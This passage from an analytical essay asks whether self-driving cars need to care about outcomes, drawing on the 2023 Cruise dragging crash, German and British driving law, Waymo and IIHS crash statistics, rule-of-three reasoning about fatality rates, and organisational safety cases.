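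To match the judgement of a driver who cares about the outcome, a machine would need a standing objective that covers every kind of harm to people, and enough knowledge of the world to recognise new ways in which harm can happen. Engineers can supply the objective by adding a penalty for harm. The knowledge is hard to supply, and general-purpose models have only part of it. Caring can't replace that knowledge, because a driver who cares deeply about a cyclist but doesn't know that scarves catch in wheels won't react to the cyclist's loose scarf either.

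### Decisions taken in advance

If a driving system doesn't care about the outcome, perhaps we shouldn't say that it decides at all. Wheeler, in *Autonomy*, distinguishes two senses in which a machine can be autonomous. It is autonomous in the mild sense if people have given it control of some activity, and in the demanding sense only if it can form its own plan of life and revise it in light of experience. Wheeler holds that self-driving cars are autonomous only in the mild sense, and so cannot be to blame for a crash.

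He treats autonomy as a matter of degree and borrows three measures of it from the philosopher Margaret Boden. The first is how far an agent's own past has shaped its behaviour. The second is how far the mechanisms behind that behaviour arose within the agent, without an outside designer. The third is whether the agent can reflect on those mechanisms and change them. A learned driving system has some autonomy by the first measure, although every car in a fleet usually has the same past because the cars run copies of one trained network. It scores low on the second, since engineers choose its design and training, and close to zero on the third.

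The philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin and the writer Nathalie Weidenfeld go further in their book *Digital Humanism*. They argue that software doesn't decide anything, because a decision needs an agent who acts for reasons. On their view, the car only appears to decide, and its programmers made the decision earlier. This agrees with Roff's and Schäffner's view of where the moral decisions lie. It also changes what premise 5 is about, because people who can care about the outcome would then have made the decision.

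Their description exactly fits the one-second delay in Tempe, because Uber's engineers chose that delay and knew why, but it fits the behaviour of a learned network less well. Engineers choose the network's recordings, rewards and tests, but they don't choose what it will do when a man on stilts steps off the kerb, and they may be as surprised as anyone. Wheeler worries about this. He cites an experiment by Szegedy and colleagues in which a network that had learned to tell images of cars from other images no longer classified the cars as cars after the researchers altered a few pixels, by too little for the human eye to see. Such networks sometimes categorise things differently from us, and nobody decided in advance that they should. The engineers remain responsible for putting the network on the road, but in doing so they decide to accept a risk, which is much less specific than deciding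 how to treat the man on stilts.

Programming in advance also requires consistency. Suryana and colleagues point out that a driving system has to apply its trade-offs between safety and traffic flow across all vehicles, whereas drivers settle these conflicts case by case.

Wheeler ends by suggesting that part of the solution may be a machine that knows how its actions affect sentient beings and can reflect on this. He thinks such a machine would be even less likely to do unknowing harm if it were autonomous in the demanding sense, provided that empathy for people shaped its plans. He calls this speculative, and empathy is a lot to assume. The experiments on simulated agents suggest that having a stake of one's own doesn't by itself produce concern for others. Building a machine that knows the consequences of its actions is a more modest goal, and the lack of such knowledge had a terrible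 effect in San Francisco.

### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan and a Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside set off side by side when a traffic light turned green. A woman was crossing the street on the far side of the junction, against the signal. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the path of the robotaxi, which braked but ran into her almost at once and came to a stop. The robotaxi then started moving again to pull over, and dragged her about 20 feet, reaching a little over 7 mph, before it stopped again with her underneath. She survived with serious injuries.

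The two main accounts of what happened are the California Department of Motor Vehicles' order of 24 October 2023 suspending Cruise's permits, and a January 2024 report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Cruise commissioned and published the report, but it is highly critical of the company.

Exponent found that the software detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a minor collision of that type. One of the side cameras showed the woman's legs, but the software did not identify them as part of a person or track them. The car finally stopped because the software treated a wheel that was not turning as expected as a possible fault, not because of the woman.

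Was care missing, or a correct belief about where she was? The table shows what different deciders would probably do with each belief.

| | Believes another car has clipped the side | Believes a woman is underneath |
|---|---|---|
| Driver who cares about her | Pulls over | Stays put |
| System with a large penalty for harming people | Pulls over | Stays put |
| Driver who cares only about getting away | Drives off | May drive off |

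The first two rows are the same. Even a very caring driver with the wrong belief would have pulled over, out of consideration for other traffic. A system that feels nothing would have stayed where it was if it had the right belief and its engineers had given enough weight to harming people. The third row shows that a correct belief isn't enough, because something, whether concern or a number, has to give weight to the woman's safety. The driver of the Nissan was human and so capable of concern, but still fled the scene.

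Belief and care are not as separate as this implies, because people who care about somebody try to find out what has happened to them. According to Exponent, an attentive human driver would have known that some sort of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. A driver who had seen a woman fall in front of the car and then lost sight of her would have been desperate to know where she was. Such a driver might also have heard her scream, or seen bystanders waving. This is Tronto's fourth phase, and a person underneath the car apparently had no way to affect what it did next.

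But wanting to know doesn't depend on desperation either. Suppose staying put blocks a lane and does 1 unit of harm, while pulling over does none unless somebody is underneath, in which case it does 1,000. Staying put is then better whenever *q*, the probability that somebody is there, is greater than 0.001. A pedestrian who has just disappeared from view in front of the bumper surely makes *q* much greater than that. As far as one can tell from the reports, the car's software relied on a single reading of the collision, in which nobody was underneath, rather than weighing *q* and accepting the risk. Engström and colleagues' model driver failed in much the same way when it assigned a hidden pedestrian a probability of zero.

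Koopman drew such lessons from the crash in a 2024 analysis, stressing that a car needs an accurate picture of the situation after a collision before it moves, and that it should respond to nearby accidents. The second lesson applies to the moments before the robotaxi reached the woman, when a careful driver might have slowed on seeing a pedestrian still in the road ahead and another car about to hit her.

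In November 2023 Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed the software so that they would remain stationary after a crash like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a collision with a similar risk of serious injury might recur once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. An event that rare may never have come up in Cruise's own driving, but it was easy to imagine that a pedestrian hit by a car could end up under it. If the company failed to take care, it did so when it decided what its cars should do after a collision, as Nida-Rümelin and Weidenfeld's argument would imply.

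### Careful conduct in German and British law

Lawmakers have had to decide whether to require care itself or only its results. The German ethics commission of 2017 held that engineers can't standardise decisions between one life and another in a way that replaces or anticipates the decision of a responsible driver with the capacity for moral judgement. It reasoned from criminal law, under which a driver who kills one person in an emergency to save several others acts unlawfully but isn't necessarily culpable. A court reaches that verdict afterwards, taking the special circumstances into account, and nobody can readily turn it into a general rule that applies beforehand.

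This is a good reason not to program such choices in detail, but it does little to support premise 5. The law may excuse a driver who acted under the pressure of the moment without holding that the driver chose well. Engineers are under no such pressure, so they can't claim the same excuse for a rule that sacrifices somebody. The commission therefore ruled out any distinction between victims by age, sex or physical condition, and said that nobody may offset one victim against another. It allowed that a general design to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable. Germany's 2021 law on autonomous driving adopted part of this position. It requires the system to give human life the highest priority and forbids it to weigh lives by personal characteristics. Engineers can meet both requirements without building a car that cares about the outcome.

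The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a standard for driving in general. It requires the government to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Almost the same words appear in the Road Traffic Act 1988, under which a person is guilty of careless driving if the way they drive falls below what would be expected of a competent and careful driver. Both standards apply to conduct, and neither requires concern for others. A mother who is devoted to her children still falls below the 1988 standard if she pulls out without looking, while a driver who always looks can meet it even if he is indifferent to everyone.

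Regulators can also express careful conduct in numbers, at least for simple cases. Suryana and colleagues describe United Nations guidelines that compare an automated vehicle with models of a "competent and careful" driver when another car cuts in or the car in front slows down. The measures include the time gap to the car in front and the time left before a collision. The researchers note that these cases are ethically straightforward because everyone benefits if the car avoids a crash. The models don't cover how a careful driver would treat the slow cyclist and the double yellow lines, where an action that benefits one person puts another at risk.

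The British standard is not yet fully in operation because much of the Act, which became law in May 2024, depends on further regulations. In June 2025 the government brought the planned start of small commercial pilots without a safety driver forward to spring 2026, and said it aimed to implement the whole Act in the second half of 2027. It asked for evidence on the safety principles in summer 2025, and a wider call for evidence on the rules closed in March 2026.

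How the standard applies will depend largely on how specific the principles are. Taken at face value, it would rule out what the Cruise car did after its first stop, since Exponent concluded that an attentive driver would not have driven on. A court or regulator could reach that finding from the car's movements and sensor records alone. A standard that listed only time gaps and braking distances would not cover the car's worst mistake, because the car was stationary with nothing in front of it at the time.

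## What crash data and safety engineering say about the gap

Conclusion B, that machines are less fit for safety-critical control, is easier to test than conclusion A because driverless taxis have now covered enough miles for researchers to compare their crashes with those of human drivers. A low crash rate would be strong evidence against B, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that machines handle unforeseen events worse than humans do, because such events make up only a tiny part of any crash record.

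### Waymo's own figures

Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, because no other operator publishes its mileage in comparable detail. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company estimates how many crashes human drivers would have had over the same distance, using police-reported crashes and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same counties. It leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the human rate for injury crashes, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of them are not reported to the police.

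The table shows crashes in which anyone was hurt, whoever was at fault.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

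Across all crash types, Waymo's cars had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. The reduction was also 82% for crashes that set off an airbag, and 95% for those that killed or seriously injured someone. The 95% reduction is based on only about 3 crashes, compared with 58 expected at the human rate. If the human rate is exact, the 95% confidence interval for this reduction runs from about 85% to 99%. The count of 3 may also be slightly low, because Waymo lists a crash's severity as "unknown" until it obtains the police report. Some types of crash show no clear difference. For example, Waymo's cars had 9 head-on crashes that set off an airbag, compared with an expected 13, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

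Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed papers. In 2024, Kusano and colleagues reported an 80% lower rate of injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. In 2025 they extended the comparison to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) notes that the largest reduction in the 2025 paper was in crashes between vehicles at intersections. The overall reduction in injury crashes has barely changed since 2024, while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold.

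Insurance claims capture crashes that are never reported to the police. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25 million miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that Waymo's vehicles had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general. Compared with people driving the newest cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so modern safety equipment explains very little of the difference.

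### An independent count

The best outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used Waymo's mileage figures but judged the crashes themselves. During the period they studied, companies had to report even trivial contact to NHTSA, whereas human drivers often don't report minor damage to anyone. The researchers therefore read the descriptions of 977 incidents from several companies and asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They counted doubtful cases as crashes, which biases the comparison against the machines.

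Waymo's driverless cars had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. Their rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles was 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval, 60% to 75%). Injury crashes were 81% less frequent.

In two-vehicle crashes, Waymo's cars rear-ended another vehicle twice, while other vehicles rear-ended them 13 times. This probably explains why front-to-rear crashes show the smallest reduction in Waymo's table. Teoh and colleagues judged Waymo's car to be the main contributor in 5 of the 64 crashes and possibly in 5 more.

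The study adds little evidence about people outside cars. It includes one Waymo crash with a pedestrian and three with cyclists, and the interval for cyclists runs from 62% fewer crashes than human drivers to almost four times as many. The figures most relevant to premise 5, about the safety of strangers on foot, therefore come mainly from the company. If they are accurate, Waymo's system injures far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, even though it cares about nobody and the drivers presumably do care.

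The two sources also give different crash rates for human drivers. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27, or about 1.87 after allowing for unreported crashes. Most of the remaining gap is presumably because Waymo gives extra weight to the dense streets where its cars drive, whereas the IIHS study covers the whole urban area. Waymo's own rate in the city is 0.67, which is 90% below its benchmark but only 64% below 1.87. Austin was the only city in the IIHS study where Waymo had a higher crash rate than human drivers, and that 3% difference was based on just two Waymo crashes.

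### Which roads and which drivers

The comparison covers only the roads where Waymo chooses to drive. The company maps an area before it carries passengers there, none of its five cities gets much snow, and the crash rates exclude freeways. *Data*, an Arizona news article, reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to fix how its cars handled construction sites. Avoiding situations that a system handles badly is a sensible way to prevent crashes, but it doesn't show that the system could handle them.

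Waymo's cars also had nobody inside to injure in 31 of their 64 crashes in the IIHS study. Empty cars can't explain the whole advantage, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the vehicle, and Waymo's reduction in airbag crashes is about as large as its reduction in injuries.

The human drivers in these comparisons include people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues point out that this measures the machine against how people drive on average, not against how well a person could drive. Sober, attentive drivers would match Waymo's injury crash rate only if their own rate were less than a fifth of the average. Nobody knows whether it is, because nobody records how many miles people drive sober and attentive. The average driver is the right benchmark for deciding whether a robotaxi makes a street safer than it is now, but the attentive driver is a better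 one for the argument in premises 3 to 6, which is about human judgement when people are using it.

Waymo's crash rate also measures the software and its remote staff together. When a Waymo car meets a confusing situation, it can send a remote worker a request for information about the scene. Waymo cites an independent audit that found its cars still count as autonomous. A remote worker can't help when a child steps out a second before impact, but may be very useful when the car has stopped in front of something it can't interpret. Some of the judgement that premise 1 requires may therefore still come from people.

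Much less is known about other companies. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 driverless Cruise crashes that a person would probably or possibly have reported. They judged Cruise's car to be at least possibly the main contributor in 22% of these, compared with 16% for Waymo. They could not calculate crash rates for Cruise, or for Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox, because federal rules don't require operators to report mileage and only Waymo had published enough. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* covers every driverless operator but compares only the mix of crash types, so a company whose cars crash often would look the same as one whose cars rarely crash if both had the usual mix. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, calls driverless cars safer than human drivers "on a limited scale" in the institute's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), but he is referring only to Waymo's.

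### How many miles it takes to learn about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles provide limited evidence about them. If a fleet has a true rate of λ deaths per mile and the deaths occur independently, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

P(no deaths) = e^(−λn)

This probability falls to 5% when λn is almost exactly 3. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a death, we can therefore be 95% confident that its true death rate is below 3/*n* per mile. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

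NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) puts the US rate at 1.19 deaths per 100 million miles for 2024. To show a lower rate, a fleet would have to drive about 252 million miles without a death (3 ÷ 1.19 × 100 million). To show a rate below the agency's 2025 estimate of 1.10, it would have to drive about 273 million.

Waymo has driven about that far, but two people have died in crashes involving its cars. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in one of the others. In September 2025, according to *Data*, a motorcyclist in Arizona ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. Waymo's car did little or nothing to cause either death, but both count here because the human figures also include drivers who were not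 at fault. With two deaths, the 3 in the rule becomes about 6.3, and the fleet needs 529 million miles to show a rate below 1.19 per 100 million miles.

The national rate is not an ideal benchmark because it includes freeways and country roads and counts each death once, even when two drivers were involved in the crash. In the IIHS study, human drivers on city streets were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles driven. To show that its rate is significantly lower than that, a fleet with two fatal crashes would need about 286 million miles, slightly more than Waymo had covered by June 2026. Waymo also says it has not yet driven far enough to show a statistically significant difference in deaths.

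The calculation also assumes that the driver stayed the same for all the miles. Waymo replaces its software regularly, and a new version may be better or worse than the last. If a version covers 20 million miles without a death, the rule of three shows only that its death rate is below 15 per 100 million miles, a limit more than 12 times the US rate. Waymo's total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need well over a year to reach 252 million miles.

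Waymo defends pooling by arguing that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology and that recent miles make up most of its total. Both points are fair for judging how much good the service has done so far, but they are less reassuring about a newly installed update.

### Rare failures in a good average

An excellent average can also hide a serious weakness. For example, a strange situation might occur once in 20 million miles, with human drivers injuring somebody 10% of the time and the driving system doing so 90% of the time. Over 271.3 million miles, it would occur about 14 times, and the system would injure somebody in about 12 of these cases, compared with one or two for human drivers. Those 12 crashes would be hard to notice among the roughly 180 injury crashes that Waymo's cars actually had.

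A defender of the narrower claim can therefore accept all of Waymo's figures. But those extra crashes, about 11, would be few compared with the 841 injury crashes that the company says its cars avoided. Conclusion B would hold only if the rare failures were much more harmful than ordinary crashes, or more frequent than this. Waymo replies that at its scale many difficult situations, such as a pedestrian appearing from behind a parked car, happen regularly. That is a good answer for hazards that drivers know about, but the company's list can't include situations that nobody has thought of.

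### The attentive driver and the Santa Monica collision

Simulation can compensate for the lack of data on attentive drivers. Waymo's model of an attentive driver, NIEON (short for "non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), has a response time based on recordings of real drivers, and responds sooner when surprising evidence builds up faster. Engineers reconstruct a crash, replace one of the drivers with the model, and calculate whether it would have avoided the collision.

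Waymo's early studies simulated fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona. Its system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to respond. In 2022, Waymo reported results for a set of responding drivers. NIEON, its model of an always-attentive human driver, would have prevented 62.5% of the crashes, and its own system 75%. If these figures are right, attention alone would prevent most such deaths, and the machine's advantage over an attentive person is much smaller than its advantage over the average driver. Waymo ran the simulations itself, and they cover only kinds of crash that have already happened to people.

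Waymo used a model of this type to defend its car after the Santa Monica collision, estimating that a fully attentive human driver would have hit the girl at about 14 mph, whereas the car hit her at under 6 mph. *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes a statement in which the company calls the model "peer-reviewed", but peer review of the model doesn't cover its use in this case. The statement gives no response time or braking force for the hypothetical driver.

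If the car and an attentive human both brake at 7 m/s², the car needs 3.6 metres to slow from 17 mph to 6, while the human needs 1.3 metres to slow from 17 mph to 14. The human therefore starts braking 2.3 metres later, a distance that takes 0.3 seconds to cover at 17 mph. The company is in effect claiming that an attentive human would have reacted about a third of a second later than the car, which is plausible.

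But the calculation assumes that the human driver would also have been doing 17 mph. From 15 mph, the limit in the school zone the car had just left, stopping takes 3.2 metres. If the girl had run out at the same distance, the car would have stopped just short of her, though the margin is too small to rely on. A human driver at 10 mph would have needed only 1.4 metres and stopped in time even with the slower response. So the company can be right about reactions while Koopman is right that they weren't the main issue.

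According to BGR's *A Waymo Driverless Car Hit A Child*, NHTSA is considering whether the car obeyed the posted limits and whether it was cautious enough. BGR adds that a human driver would know to watch for children and would take more care because an SUV blocked the view. A good driver would, but many drivers pass schools at more than 17 mph. NHTSA and the NTSB, which is also investigating, don't need to establish whether the car cared about the girl, because its speed and position on the approach are on record.

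### Putting care into the organisation

Engineers have a practical answer to the objection that a driving system cares about nobody. The people who build and run it can care, and can make sure their concern affects what it does.

They can start with explicit limits. A planner that adds up penalties may accept a little more danger in return for saving time, but it can't trade away a limit. For example, engineers can require that a car passing parked vehicles is always able to stop within *d* metres:

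vt + v²/2b ≤ d

Here *v* is the speed, *t* the response time and *b* the braking. With a response time of 0.5 seconds, braking of 7 m/s² and *d* set at 10 metres, the car may travel at up to 32 km/h. In 2017 researchers at the Israeli company Mobileye published a similar set of rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, which includes a duty of caution where the view is blocked. Although the formula itself has no concern for children, a person who sets *d* at 10 metres near a school instead of 20 may well do so out of concern for them.

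Engineers also give the car a fallback, usually a controlled stop, for when it can no longer drive safely. The stop has to suit the circumstances, as the Cruise crash showed. Remote staff can then help with situations the software doesn't understand, if there is time to ask them. After a crash or a near miss, other employees review what happened and change the software.

A safety case is meant to tie these measures together. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to put on the road. Waymo says it breaks down the hazards, sets a standard the system must meet for each, and tests every new software version against these standards before release. The aim is "absence of unreasonable risk", and the company says its crash statistics serve as a later check. A safety case can therefore cover a hazard that has never caused a crash, but only if someone has anticipated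 it.

This arrangement leaves careful thinking to people who have time for it. A reviewer who reads about an injured child can spend weeks working out how to prevent the next injury, whereas a driver has about a second to react. But the reviewer isn't there when the car meets something new. In late 2025 a Waymo in San Francisco killed a neighbourhood cat called KitKat. According to the Los Angeles Times, video shows the cat under the car for several seconds, with a woman crouched alongside trying to coax it out, before the car pulled away. Critics said a human driver would easily have noticed that something was wrong. People run over cats too, so one case is little evidence of how often either kind of driver does it. But this was not a split-second emergency, and a driver who saw the woman would probably have waited, even without knowing what she was doing. For the car to do the same, somebody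 must have taught it that a person crouching by a wheel is a reason not to move, or it must be able to work that out.

### Commercial pressure and shared mistakes

An organisation also has to balance care against its other aims. Suppose that driving more slowly past schools costs a company 2 cents a trip and prevents one injury in every 10 million trips. Each injury prevented then costs the company $200,000. If the injury does $1 million worth of harm but the company expects to pay only $100,000 in compensation, it saves money by not slowing down. Its managers may then overrule engineers who care a great deal about children.

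Koopman has long warned about this kind of pressure and thinks companies should not be the only judges of their own safety. He was the main author of UL 4600, a 2020 US standard that sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover and calls for independent assessment. The pressure that affects a company's other decisions can also affect a safety case it writes and approves itself.

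The second objection is that every car in a fleet can make the same mistake. Suppose 1,000 cars pass a confusing new road layout on its first day. If each has a human driver with a 1% chance of misreading it, about 10 drivers will do so. If the cars instead share software with a 1% chance of misreading it, the expected number of mistakes is also 10, but there is a 99% chance that no car goes wrong and a 1% chance that they all do. The fleet's record up to that day could be perfect. Shared mistakes also weaken the rule of three, which assumes that failures are independent.

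A company's ability to correct all its cars at once helps only if the correction works. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because cars were driving past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that on 6 November 2026 NHTSA began to examine whether that recall had worked, in a query covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the reported incidents took place after 17 November 2025, the date by which Waymo said the corrected software was fully in place. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, also reports that the agency is now questioning the remedy itself. The rule about school buses is simple and well known, so the slow progress is worrying.

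Central control worked better on freeways. Waymo had already taken its cars off them by the time of the June recall over closed construction zones (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Shared software makes a mistake easier to contain once somebody has noticed it, since nobody could withdraw every human driver who tends to misread a closed ramp.

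The third objection is that no driver bears the consequences of a crash. A driver who kills a child may go to prison and will probably never get over it. When a driverless car kills a child, the company's loss is mostly financial, and no single employee may feel responsible. Still, Teoh and colleagues observe that one crash each was enough to shut down the driverless programmes at Uber and Cruise. But a company that fears publicity has a reason to hide crashes as well as prevent them, and in 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to NHTSA about its crash.

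Koopman and the law professor William Widen have proposed that the law treat the driving system as a driver with the same duty of care as a person, and hold the manufacturer responsible when the system drives negligently. An injured pedestrian would then need to show only that a careful human would have driven differently, not that the software was defective. This would change the calculation in the school example without making anyone in the company care more about children. A company that expected to pay the full $1 million for an injury would save money by slowing down.
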